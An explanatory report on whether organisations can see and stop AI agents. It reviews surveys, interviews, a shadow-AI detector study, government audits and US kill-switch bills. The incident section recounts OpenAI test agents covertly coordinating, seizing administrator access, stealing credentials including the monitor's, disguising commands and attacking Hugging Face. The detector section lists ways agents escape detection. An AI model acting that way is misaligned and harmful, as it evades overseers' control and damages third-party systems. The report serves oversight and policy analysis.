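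Press coverage can add errors. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* reports that 65% of companies in Cequence's survey had seen an agent act outside its intended scope. It adds that 29% "of those" suffered a measurable impact and 36% caught a near miss. Since 29 and 36 add up to 65, these are probably shares of all respondents. In that case, 29% of companies suffered a measurable impact, whereas SecureWorld's wording implies 19%.

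### What the surveys agree on

It is reasonable to take the surveys seriously despite these problems, because their results agree on some points even though the sponsors sell different products and their pollsters used different questions. The clearest agreement is that few organisations say they can stop an agent quickly. ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own* describes one of the surveys in the table, by the security company Salt.

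| Survey | Standard | Share who met it |
|---|---|---|
| Gravitee, October 2026 | Can revoke a rogue agent's access within an hour | 6% |
| Salt, 2026 | Can automatically stop an agent that behaves unexpectedly | 17.5% |
| Okta, 2026 | Can revoke a rogue agent's access within minutes | 26% |
| Cequence, 2026 | Can detect and contain an out-of-scope action within minutes by automated means | 32% |
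| ISACA, 2026 | Could halt an AI system within 60 minutes | 32% |

No survey found that more than a third of organisations could stop an AI system quickly. If a majority could, the two highest figures would both have to be at least 18 percentage points too low. Random error could not be that large in samples of this size, but a shared bias could, since all five sponsors benefit if companies seem unprepared.

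The surveys are also less independent than their number suggests. The Cloud Security Alliance alone announced two of them within five days in April 2026, one in *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) and the other, a survey for Token Security, in Cloud Security Alliance (2026). If it recruits from the same members and contacts each time, its surveys will share any bias in that group.

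Respondents, however, have a reason to understate the gaps, because a security chief who says the company cannot stop its agents is admitting to a failure in their own job. In AvePoint's survey, more than four in five organisations were confident they could prevent unauthorised access to data through AI, but SecureWorld reports that up to 72% of those had suffered such an incident in the previous 12 months. Some may have fixed the problem since, but if many had not, the real gaps are larger than the surveys suggest. Other respondents will exaggerate the gaps, perhaps to get a bigger security budget, but they would have to outnumber the overconfident ones by a wide margin for most organisations to have a fast stop. The finding that most do not have one is therefore fairly safe.

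The surveys' findings on records are less consistent. In Salt's survey, 12.5% could consistently trace an agent's complete path from instruction to outcome. That is in line with Gravitee's October result but far below Cequence's, where more than half had complete audit trails, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Most organisations may well have incomplete records, but the surveys differ too much to establish this.

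The surveys agree least on how many organisations cannot stop an agent at all. The available figures range from Okta's 5% to Kiteworks' 60%, but they measure different things, and none supports a claim that "x% of companies cannot shut down their AI".

### Why most of the reported trends are unreliable

WRITER reports that the share of executives who call AI adoption a massive disappointment rose from 34% to 48% in a year, but the two surveys sampled different populations. WRITER's *68% of C-suite Say AI Adoption Has Caused Division at Their Company* (2025) describes a survey of 1,600 people in the US alone, while the 2026 sample also included Europeans. If half of the 2026 executives were European and American opinion had not changed, 62% of the Europeans would have had to call adoption a massive disappointment to produce the 48% figure. That is a large gap between two similar groups, so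 part of the rise may be real. WRITER could show how much by publishing the American results separately.

The fall in kill switches between Kiteworks' two surveys could reflect a change in which companies responded rather than in what companies do, and the wording of the questions also changed. Gravitee's comparison of April and October 2026 is somewhat better because Gravitee repeated its questions within six months, but a change in respondents could still affect the results. To measure a trend, a sponsor would have to ask the same organisations the same questions and report how many dropped out between surveys.

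## What interviews, measurements and inspections show

Researchers and auditors have also studied visibility by interviewing managers at length, testing software that searches for agents, and comparing government inventories with other records. These studies are far smaller than the surveys, but they give a better idea of what organisations can see and what they miss.

### Unapproved AI at infrastructure operators

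Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, interviewed 32 people at 27 Australian operators of communications, energy and water services for *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026). Most participants were executives, senior managers or heads of digital and data teams. The interviews took place between December 2025 and April 2026 and lasted 45 to 60 minutes each.

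Only one organisation reported no shadow AI, which its representative attributed to blocking unapproved tools early. At the other 26, participants described staff using public chatbots, most often ChatGPT, to draft documents, look up regulations or get help with code. One participant estimated that 80% or 90% of people did so, and another admitted preparing a technical report this way. Staff often kept using public tools after their employer supplied an approved one.

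Only the organisation that blocked early reported no shadow AI, which is weak evidence that blocking works. Participants elsewhere pointed out that employees can use their own phones, or photograph a screen and upload the picture, so this organisation may have less shadow AI than the others or may only detect less of it.

Participants could see mainly traffic from company computers to known AI websites. Many organisations used software that raises an alert when sensitive data leaves the company, and at one of them it raised more than 1,300 alerts in a month. Another organisation found from its logs that staff had uploaded a huge volume of documents to ChatGPT. But several participants said their organisations did not formally monitor or block public AI tools.

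Personal devices were the most obvious blind spot. Some organisations kept some visibility by allowing unapproved public chatbots on work computers, because they expected a ban to move the same activity to phones, where they could not see it at all.

Another blind spot was AI inside approved software. Vendors switched on new AI features in routine updates, sometimes mentioning them only in small print, and changed the underlying model without notice. An inventory would still list the product correctly but would not record what it could now do. One participant described how an employee could use an AI tool to work out a colleague's pay from documents the employee was already allowed to open. This would break no access rule, so an access log would probably show nothing unusual.

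#### Why the denials of unapproved agents are weak evidence

Participants reported no unapproved agents, and several said outright that they had none. One described the unapproved use at their organisation as "just chat".

Other parts of the interviews make these denials less convincing. A few participants said that staff had built their own systems for searching internal documents with a language model, and one said that management found out only when the builders wanted to share them. Some administrators could install anything they liked, and developers sometimes set up models before asking for approval. Managers may therefore also be unaware of agents that staff have built but not disclosed.

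The participants who denied having agents may still be right, because infrastructure operators face strict regulation and adopt AI cautiously, and some had turned off agent features in approved products. But these participants could only say that they had not seen any agents, and most did not describe a search that would have found one.

Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues acknowledge that senior leaders may not know what happens in individual teams. They recruited participants through professional networks and did not try to estimate how common shadow AI is, so the figure of 26 out of 27 is not a national rate.

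### How teams oversee agents they built themselves

The people who build an agent know far more about it than an executive does. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2026), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues surveyed 306 builders between July and October 2025 and based their main results on the 86 whose systems were in production or pilot use. They also interviewed 20 teams about deployed or pilot systems.

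These teams gave their agents little autonomy. Of the 60 builders who answered a question about autonomy, 68% said their agent took at most 10 steps before a person intervened, and 47% said fewer than 5. In 16 of the 20 interview cases, the team had fixed the order of tasks in advance. For example, one agent that prepares requests for insurance approval always checks the patient's coverage, then the medical need, then the risks, and decides only how to complete each task. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and that team confined the agent to a sandbox, an isolated environment where automated tests check the work.

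A step limit stops an agent automatically, even if nobody has noticed an error. Each refund takes the hypothetical retailer's agent four steps. With a limit of 10 steps, the agent could pay out two wrong refunds, or $100, before a person looked at its work, compared with the $200,000 lost in the earlier example. The limit only helps if the person checks the work, because an employee who approves everything lets the agent continue for another 10 steps.

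Some teams also limited what an agent could change. An agent that investigates software faults could write a report for an engineer but not alter the system. Other agents had the same permissions as the employee using them, or had to pass checks in a sandbox before their changes went live.

Teams relied mostly on people to judge output. Of the 31 builders who answered this question, 74% used human checks, 52% used a second language model as a judge and 42% used fixed rules. Every interviewed team that used a model as a judge combined it with human review. The model typically scored each answer, experts reviewed those with low scores, and staff checked a random sample of the rest.

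Even these teams, which knew exactly how their agents worked, could take a long time to detect a mistake. Code can be tested immediately, but the team behind an AI agent for insurance might learn of an error only when it caused a financial loss or delayed a patient's approval. Three-quarters of the interviewed teams had no benchmark (a set of test tasks with known answers) and relied on user feedback, comparisons between versions and monitoring in use.

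The percentages are rough. Even if the samples were random, the margins of error would be about 12 percentage points for the 68% and 15 for the 74%. The builders were volunteers, and the researchers reached many of them through their own contacts and events at the University of California, Berkeley. The builders also had systems good enough to deploy or pilot, and necessarily knew that their agents existed. The results therefore probably show oversight at its best and provide little evidence about agents that nobody has listed.

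#### More agents may now be able to make changes

Agents have probably gained more freedom to act since those interviews. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, collected 177,436 public tools that agents can use through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the main open standard for connecting agents to other software. "Action" tools, which edit files, send messages or move money rather than only read or analyse information, rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026.

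Stein estimated use from downloads and could not observe whether agents called the tools. Software development accounted for 90% of downloads, so the rise may mostly reflect programmers letting agents edit code. It does not show that agents dealing with customers have fewer limits than in 2025. But a company that still assumes its agents can only read data should probably check whether they can do more.

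### What a detector can find on company computers

An organisation that doubts its inventory can search its computers for agents, but Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, explain why this is difficult. A typical agent on a laptop connects to an online service and runs commands, but so do many ordinary programming tools. For any agent, someone could write a "behavioural twin", a program that behaves identically but connects to a non-AI service. A detector that relies only on behaviour has to flag both or miss both.

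Canale and Soulis built Agent Detector, a free Windows program that compares other programs' connections with a list of known AI services and checks whether those programs have started a command line. It also uses evidence from installed software, settings and traces of past use, but does not read prompts or documents. In normal operation, it would scan each computer once an hour and show employees a notice if it found an unapproved tool.

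The detector was tested five times on one workstation with 12 artificial agents and 9 harmless programs, including three behavioural twins. An agent counted as found if the detector caught it in most runs.

| Method | Agents found, out of 12 | Harmless programs flagged, out of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| List of known program names | 0 | 0 |
| Behaviour of script-running programs | 9 | 4 |
| Behaviour of any program | 10 | 4 |
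| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 |

The list of program names matched none of the test agents because they were home-made scripts. A company that builds its inventory from lists of installed products could miss such agents for the same reason. The behavioural rules caught most of the agents but also flagged all three twins and a routine software installation.

Agent Detector's perfect score is based on only 12 agents, so the 95% confidence interval for the share it can find runs from 74% to 100%. It detected two of the 12 in only three runs out of five, and when the authors repeated the test with administrator rights, it found 11. They had also corrected the program after seeing its mistakes on the same test. An earlier version had missed four of the agents, and another had wrongly flagged one of the harmless programs. The final score shows that the corrections worked, but not how the program would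 perform on agents that were not in the test.

#### What the detector misses

Canale and Soulis also tried three harder cases, and Agent Detector missed all of them. One agent reached its model through an intermediary that was not on the list, one ran for five seconds and finished before the scan, and one ran inside a virtual machine. Agents that run wholly in the cloud leave no trace on a laptop, so the program can't find them either. It also doesn't cover personal devices or computers that don't run Windows.

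The detector can miss even agents within its reach if it scans at the wrong time. Many AI services share internet addresses with unrelated websites, so the detector has to check the computer's temporary record of recently looked-up names. In the tests, those entries expired within five minutes, after which the detector could no longer link an open connection to its AI service. If an agent keeps one connection open for hours, an hourly scan has at most about a one in twelve chance (5 ÷ 60) of falling within those first five minutes.

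An agent is easier to find if it connects repeatedly to a service with its own addresses. Agent Detector caught one such agent in 15 of 40 scans at random moments, or 38%. If the agent worked through an eight-hour day and the hourly scans were independent, the chance of at least one detection would be:

1 − (1 − 0.38)⁸ ≈ 98%

Repeated scans make up for a low detection rate only when the agent keeps running. A script that runs for a few seconds a day could go undetected for months. An inventory built from such scans will therefore list commercial products and long-running agents more reliably than small home-made ones, which are also the least likely to have gone through approval.

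### What auditors found in government records

Auditors can check an organisation's claims against its own records. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined the Canadian province's public service, which has about 55,000 staff. The audit ran from January to November 2025, according to CP24 (2026).

Between April and August 2025, Ontario government staff visited 400 AI websites, 244 of which Microsoft's security software rated unsafe. The government had approved only one generative AI website, Microsoft Copilot Chat, but 94% of staff use of popular generative AI sites was on unapproved ones.

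The Ontario government's cybersecurity division already tracked which popular AI sites staff visited, how many people used them and how much data they sent. But the responsible ministry had not blocked many of the unsafe sites or analysed why so few people used the approved tool. In a survey, Ontario could truthfully have said that it could detect unapproved AI, even though it did not act on the information.

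Ontario's oversight of approved systems was also incomplete. Its AI strategy promised governance across the whole public service, and a proposed AI project had to pass a risk assessment and two committees. The last stage was to track the project after approval, but the ministry had not decided who would do this, how or when.

The audit also covered AI scribes, which turn a recorded conversation between doctor and patient into medical notes. Evaluators found errors, including invented information, in the notes from most of the approved vendors' systems. Of the 20 approved vendors, 11 had supplied no outside audit report or security certificate, and 5 had not supplied required assessments of security threats and privacy. A clinic that buys one of these products could easily overestimate how thoroughly it has been checked.

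#### Inventories and other records in US agencies

The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) listed 82 AI uses in operation in its 2024 inventory. MeriTalk's *USDA AI Systems Lack Key Cybersecurity Controls, OIG Finds* reports that 73 of these had no security authorisation and did not appear in the department's cybersecurity tracking system. Two of the nine authorised uses lacked required documents, so at most 7 of the 82 (9%) had both an authorisation and the required documents.

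The department's AI inventory and its security records therefore differed widely on the same systems. The inventory may also have omitted systems, because the department compiled it once a year from its own offices' reports, and inspectors could not confirm that it was complete. The USDA Office of Inspector General (2026) attributes the gaps to a decision to prioritise introducing AI over security and governance controls.

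Inventories can also list AI that is not running. FedScoop's *SBA behind the eightball on AI use case reporting, GAO finds* describes a review of the US Small Business Administration (SBA) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. In 2024 the SBA had an internal list of 21 AI uses. Officials told the GAO that by March 2025 all of them had been retired, paused or never put into use. The SBA had used AI since at least 2021, and a 2022 law required an inventory every year, but the agency did not publish one until March 2026.

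Managers at the IRS, the US tax agency, told inspectors they had checked the quality of the data behind their AI systems. FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* reports that inspectors looked at five systems and found no testing documents for four. The managers may well have done the checks, but nobody else can confirm this without records.

Not every review found a failure. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* reports that the Department of Homeland Security's January 2026 AI inventory contained the required information but gave little detail about how well immigration enforcement tools performed. Filling in every entry also does not by itself prove that the inventory lists every system.

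These reviews cover public bodies in two countries, so they don't show how common such gaps are in private companies. The inventories include older kinds of AI as well as agents. The reviews are mainly useful for showing that an organisation can have a policy, an approval process and an inventory and still not know which AI systems it is running.

### Where this evidence agrees with the surveys

The surveys seem right that unapproved AI is very common. Three-quarters of the security and IT chiefs in Saviynt's survey had found unapproved tools, and the Australian interviews and Ontario's logs suggest that use is at least as widespread. The interviews and logs also show that many organisations already know about it, which fits AvePoint's finding that only 18% could not detect whether employees used such tools.

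The surveys may overstate how many organisations have reliable inventories of their AI systems. About half of respondents to Cequence's survey said they had a reliable list of their agents. A manager at the USDA might have said the same of its AI inventory, since the department had a formal list that it updated every year. Only an inspection revealed that most entries were missing from the security system and that nobody could vouch for the rest.

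The findings conflict most clearly on unknown agents. In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey for Token Security, 82% of organisations had discovered agents they did not know about, while none of the 27 Australian operators reported any unapproved ones. Part of the difference may be real, because infrastructure operators are unusually cautious. The survey may also have counted simple automated scripts that the Australian participants would not call agents.

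But the Australian operators may also have agents they cannot see. They relied heavily on monitoring web traffic and uploads, which can easily reveal an employee using ChatGPT but is likely to miss a script that calls a model, because the network shows an encrypted connection but not which program opened it. Canale and Soulis cite a vendor's scan of nearly 10,000 programmers' working environments, which found that about half of the programmers had installed at least one MCP server, a program that gives agents access to tools. The vendor's customers probably use AI more heavily than a water company does, but the result still suggests that a manager's impression is not enough to rule agents out, and that only a search of the operators' own computers and cloud accounts could show whether they have any.

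The studies also differ from the surveys on autonomy. More than half of the managers in Avanade's survey described AI that could work without routine review or approval, whereas most of the builders Pan and colleagues surveyed said a person intervened within 10 steps. Both can be true, since an AI can complete a refund within 10 steps. The managers were also describing any AI their teams used, including bought products, while the builders were describing systems they had designed and watched closely.

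The surveys' findings on emergency stops remain largely unchecked. The Small Business Administration's pause shows that an agency can take AI out of use by an administrative decision, but the pause was for a policy review, and there was no malfunction to contain. The interviews and experiments concerned finding AI or limiting what it does, and the auditors' main findings concerned approvals, lists and records. None of these sources gives a measured time between an order to stop a faulty agent and the agent stopping.

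## What incidents show about detecting and stopping AI agents

Incident reports provide some of the timing data that surveys and audits lack. The most detailed reports cover the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was running in an internal test of their hacking skills. In August, OpenAI published a technical report with a timeline accurate to the minute. On the same day, two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, published an independent analysis of the agents' behaviour (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

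The agents were unusual because OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure what its models could do, and most of the agents ran on a research model trained to be highly persistent. In OpenAI's preliminary tests, agents could be more than 100 times less likely to break into other systems when they ran with the instructions and software of its public products. The incident is therefore little evidence of how often a retailer's agent would misbehave in this way, but it is more useful as evidence of how long a well-equipped organisation can take to notice and stop a problem. OpenAI built the models, ran the computers and kept transcripts of the agents' reasoning, and few deployers have all three advantages.

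The attack was one of several overlapping episodes between May and July. All times below are in UTC.

### The warnings in May and June

OpenAI meant its agents to work in isolation from each other. On 12 May, one of them left a message on a server that supplied the agents with software, and others later found it and began to reply. Around 26 May, about two weeks after the first message, an internal team saw an agent using this improvised message board and agents accessing the internet without permission. OpenAI does not report that anyone halted the agents as a result. The messages on that server ended only on 5 July, about 40 days later, when staff took it offline for another reason.

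A more serious episode began at 20:15 on 26 June, when agents gained administrator access to the server. The next day, a monitoring tool raised an alarm because agents were scanning the internal network. Responders traced the scan to a hacking test called ExploitGym and found that its agents were using the server to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

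The agents carried on for about eight more days, until their traffic crashed the server late on 4 July. While restoring it the next day, staff found an unauthorised administrator account and took the server offline.

Whether OpenAI was slow to detect this episode or slow to act on it depends on what counts as detection. If the alarm on 27 June counts, OpenAI detected the episode within 28 hours and then let the agents run for about eight days. If detection means understanding that agents had administrator access, it took almost nine days, and the halt followed within hours. The second definition makes the on-call staff's delay easier to excuse, since some strange behaviour is normal in a test of hacking. But they already knew that supposedly isolated agents were communicating, which was probably reason enough to pause the test.

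OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response were unaware of the message board and its significance in early July, although at least two groups of staff had seen it by then. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

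The halt on 5 July did not last. OpenAI rebuilt the server, deleted the messages, closed the weakness the agents had used and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet by 00:06 on 8 July and had a new message board that afternoon.

OpenAI had removed the agents' access but not their reason for seeking it. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, and some of those were probably impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the total but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. A retailer would make a similar mistake if it cancelled a refund agent's credentials, issued new ones and restarted the agent with the same faulty instructions.

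### How Hugging Face ended the attack

The length of the attack depends on which actions count as part of it. Hugging Face's reconstruction, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions between 02:28 on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July. Some of these were preparations on other companies' systems. According to OpenAI, its agents first obtained data from Hugging Face's production systems at 04:38 on Saturday 11 July. Measured from then, the attack lasted almost 58 hours.

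Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. It uses a language model to sort security alerts, and it discovered the compromise when this system connected several of them. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, says the company detected the intrusion "earlier this week", which probably means Monday 13 July. If so, Hugging Face took at least 43 hours to notice the intrusion and then ended it within about 14 hours.

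noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) reports that several of Hugging Face's security tools raised alerts during the attack, but the alerts' priority was never raised and nobody connected them in time. Hugging Face has since changed its system so that a serious alert pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week. The change suggests that nobody received such a page over the weekend of the attack.

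The delay was harmful because the number of agents involved was growing. Wijk and colleagues found that 53 agents posted on the main message board within three hours of its first message. About 1,200 had used it by 13 July, and roughly 700 of them took part in the attack. An hour's delay on the afternoon of 11 July, when hundreds joined, therefore probably did more damage than an hour's delay that morning.

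At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, for reasons that remain unclear. By early that day, all 11 of the most important coordinators had gone. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process terminated them, but did not confirm this. It was probably not a response to the attack because, according to OpenAI, the company did not yet know about it. The attack continued without the coordinators, and at 00:50 on 13 July the remaining agents were copying Hugging Face's source code.

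Hugging Face ended the attack by cutting network access and revoking credentials. This locked the agents out, but they kept running on OpenAI's computers. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that took the errors as a sign that the service was overloaded and decided to wait for it to recover. Another posted on the message board that its access key no longer worked. Hugging Face had no way to switch the agents off and did not yet know whose they were.

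#### The companies caught in between

The agents had also taken control of a web application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal. OpenAI's timeline shows them running code there from 08:30 on 9 July, two days before they reached Hugging Face's production systems. They used it as a base for four days, apparently without the customer noticing, until Hugging Face contacted Modal on 13 July to have them locked out.

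This customer is perhaps the closest to an ordinary company among the organisations involved. It had not deployed the agents or agreed to host them, and it depended on someone else to discover them. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the agents entered four accounts at four outside services in all, and that OpenAI planned to notify the services' owners itself.

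### How OpenAI found its own agents

On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's own agents were still active inside its research systems at the time.

Those agents had regained administrator access to the rebuilt server at 08:46 on 13 July. A monitoring tool raised an alarm about unusual access requests just over six days later, at 12:03 on 19 July. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alarm.

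Much of the damage to OpenAI's own systems happened in those hours. OpenAI's timeline shows agents reading 956 stored secrets at 14:43, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alarm. At 15:59 they gained full control of the machine that ran the server, and at 16:48 they created another administrator account. Although detection had taken far longer than the response, a halt within 30 minutes of the alarm, in line with OpenAI's new rule for its most serious alerts, would have prevented all three.

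Responders also had more work to do after the order to stop. In the first hours of 20 July, they shut down six processes that the agents had created, disabled 311 storage areas used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts. The account from the previous afternoon remained until 00:55, more than seven hours after the first runs stopped. An organisation that says it can stop an agent "within an hour" may not be counting this later work.

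#### The connection with Hugging Face

OpenAI learned largely by accident that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. On 20 July, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already done so because the credentials had been used in the attack (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). It had also found the name of OpenAI's server in its own investigation.

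Hugging Face and OpenAI each held part of the evidence. Hugging Face had a log of the intruder's actions but wrote on 16 July that it did not know which model was behind them. OpenAI had transcripts in which the agents openly discussed the attack, but its monitoring of such reasoning had focused on internal coding tools and largely left out research tests. A visible identifier on each agent might have let Hugging Face call OpenAI on 13 July. But these agents were using other people's credentials, so an identifier attached to their own logins would probably not have helped.

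Before OpenAI published its full account, Forlini argued that if the company had not known what its agents were doing, this would cast doubt on its ability to monitor them. The August report confirms that OpenAI did not know its agents were involved until 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

#### Shutting down the model

Withdrawing the research model took much longer than stopping the test. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work using this family of models had stopped. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model and others derived from it. On 29 July, it shut down one more version from the same family, which staff had only just identified.

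Nine days passed between the discovery of the link to Hugging Face and the last of these shutdowns. OpenAI had less reason to hurry once the harmful runs had stopped, so the nine days do not show how fast it could act in an emergency. Still, OpenAI missed a version of the model even though only a small number of its own staff used it. A company that uses agents from several vendors could easily miss more.

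OpenAI is now building a tool that can halt tests across the company by type of work, agent or task, and a system that ends a test if nobody responds to the alert. So responders probably had no single, reliable way to stop tests in July.

### What the records could show afterwards

OpenAI had kept most of the relevant records, but they were hard to use. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at the company's offices and studied about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). The transcripts did not include a time for each action, so the researchers estimated the times. They used about $400,000 in free computing credits, mostly to have AI agents read the transcripts, and some of those agents made errors that went unnoticed for a while.

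The agents also interfered with the records. In about 7% of the transcripts, they disguised some commands as others, apparently as small experiments. OpenAI says none of the manipulation it observed affected the logs that its monitors use. Wijk and colleagues found no case of an agent deleting or editing its log afterwards, but could not rule this out.

When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the models refused because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to a model it could run on its own computers and finished in hours what would usually take days. It recommends having such a model ready before an incident.

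### Whether detection or stopping took longer

The table compares the four episodes. "Noticed" means the first known alarm or sighting, even if nobody understood it at the time.

| Episode | Began | Noticed | Stopped | Time to notice | Time from notice to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents exchange messages | 12 May | About 26 May, by an OpenAI team | 5 July, when staff took the server offline | About 2 weeks | About 40 days |
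| Agents take over the server | 26 June, 20:15 | 27 June, by a monitoring tool | 5 July, by the same step | Under 28 hours | About 8 days |
| Attack on Hugging Face | 11 July, 04:38 | Probably 13 July, by Hugging Face's alert system | 13 July, by 14:14, when Hugging Face cut off access | Probably at least 43 hours | Probably under 15 hours |
| Agents take over the rebuilt server | 13 July, 08:46 | 19 July, 12:03, by a monitoring tool | 19 July, from 17:37, when staff ended the test runs | About 6 days | 5.5 hours to the first stops |

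Detection took longer in the two later episodes, and the response took longer in the two earlier ones. In May and June, almost all of the delay was time staff spent deciding what to do. They took the server offline on 5 July, the same day they decided to. A better kill switch would have made no difference on 27 June, because the people who could have used it thought the test should continue. This supports Sultan Meghji's argument that knowing when to use a kill switch is harder than having one.

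OpenAI says the system it now uses to monitor its models' written reasoning would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The claim is plausible because the agents wrote openly about their plans. But OpenAI tested the system on an attack it already knew about, and the alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it. The independent researchers did not check the claim.

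Some automated systems do damage too quickly for a person to decide whether to stop them. Knight Capital's malfunctioning trading program lost about $9.8 million a minute in August 2012. At that rate, a firm that took the 30 minutes OpenAI now allows for checking an alert would lose about $293 million. Knight's program was not an AI agent, but an agent that trades could lose money just as fast. A firm that runs one would need an automatic halt at a preset loss, with people deciding only whether to restart.

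### Incidents that nobody notices

Published incidents are the ones that somebody noticed, so they cannot show how often agents misbehave unnoticed. The agents in these incidents also acted conspicuously, by scanning a network, crashing a server and attacking a company that had its own security team. An agent that pays a few wrong refunds a day would be less conspicuous and might run for months before anyone noticed.

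The bias also affects the times in the table. Published detection times look long because an agent that staff catch within minutes rarely does enough harm to be reported publicly. Incidents that stay hidden have the longest detection times, but they are missing from the table too. The four episodes are also not independent evidence, because they all involve the same developer and three of them concern the same server.

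The July attack led OpenAI to search its records, where it found an earlier incident that could easily have stayed hidden. On 26 May, more than six weeks before the attack, agents in an unrelated test had used other people's exposed credentials to create files and run small programs on Hugging Face's public platform. OpenAI described this publicly in August.

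## What laws and official guidance ask for

By late November 2026, none of the US proposals on emergency shutdown appeared to have become law. The most detailed proposal would require the companies that run the largest AI models to be able to switch them off, but would not apply to ordinary deployers. The European Union's AI Act also puts duties on deployers, and treats monitoring a system and stopping it as parts of the same task. Those duties do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

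### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the US House of Representatives on 23 July. It would require certain companies to keep the technical means to stop a model from answering requests, cut off all its users, suspend a single account or pattern of use, and shut the model down. After an incident, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) could order a company to take any of these steps. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* notes that the company would carry out the order itself and DHS would get no switch of its own.

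The bill covers a company only if it meets three conditions:

- it operates an AI system that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, or a product that contains one
- it offers that system to others, for example as an online service
- it earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year, counting the income of its affiliates

The bill's kill switch requirement could apply to a company that did not build the model, so Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) is close but not exact in describing it as a duty on developers. A software vendor that sells agents running on someone else's model could be covered if it earned enough from them, but a retailer that uses such an agent to handle refunds would almost certainly not be.

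A developer that uses a model only internally also falls outside the definition. Yet TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* reports that lawmakers cite OpenAI's July incident in support of the bill, and the agents in that incident ran mostly on an internal research model. The bill also excludes anything that happens during "structured testing", although an attack on another company's live systems might well count as outside the test. The draft is dated 13 July, about a week before OpenAI's disclosure, which may explain why the bill fits the incident poorly. DHS could close the gap, since the bill requires it to update its definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that.

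#### When DHS could order a shutdown

DHS would first have to determine that a "covered incident" had occurred. One kind is unintended conduct by an AI system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. At $500 a minute, the hypothetical retailer's agent would take about 139 days to lose that much.

The other kinds have no damage threshold. They occur when a system sabotages a shutdown instruction, hides from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, or pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend ("loss of control"). Taken literally, loss of control could cover minor faults, since an agent that closes complaints unresolved to improve its response times arguably has an unintended goal. The bill's examples are more serious, such as a system that removes its safety restrictions or gains access to its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained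 model), so DHS would probably use the power more narrowly than the wording allows.

A company would have to act on an order "as soon as practicable", with no fixed time limit. It would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, tell users how the order might affect them, and confirm that it had complied. DHS would then verify this. The company could ask DHS to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. If DHS did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also ask a federal appeals court to review the order.

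Fines could reach $2 million a day for breaking the general duties and $20 million a day for breaking the rules on emergency orders. For a company just above the revenue threshold, 25 days of the higher fine would equal a year's income from the model.

The bill requires much less on visibility. A company would have to report an incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, but it wouldn't have to monitor its models, so it would have no duty to report an incident it failed to notice. The bill doesn't require regular tests of the shutdown capability either, although DHS might add them when it writes the detailed rules.

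#### The bill's prospects

The House of Representatives lists the bill as H.R. 9917, and PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act* still showed it in committee at the end of August. Lieu argues in *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) that continuing attacks by AI agents make passing it urgent. If Congress does not pass the bill before its current term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

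Other federal proposals have got no further. An attempt to pass the AI Emergency Button Act quickly in the Senate failed on 16 September, and a House version followed on 24 September. On 19 November, three members of the House released an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which would allow the government to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger", according to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*.

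### The Stop Rogue AI Act

A separate bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, deals with what deployers can see and control. Its sponsors are Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported on 3 September that they were introducing it that day, but their press release dates the introduction to 9 September.

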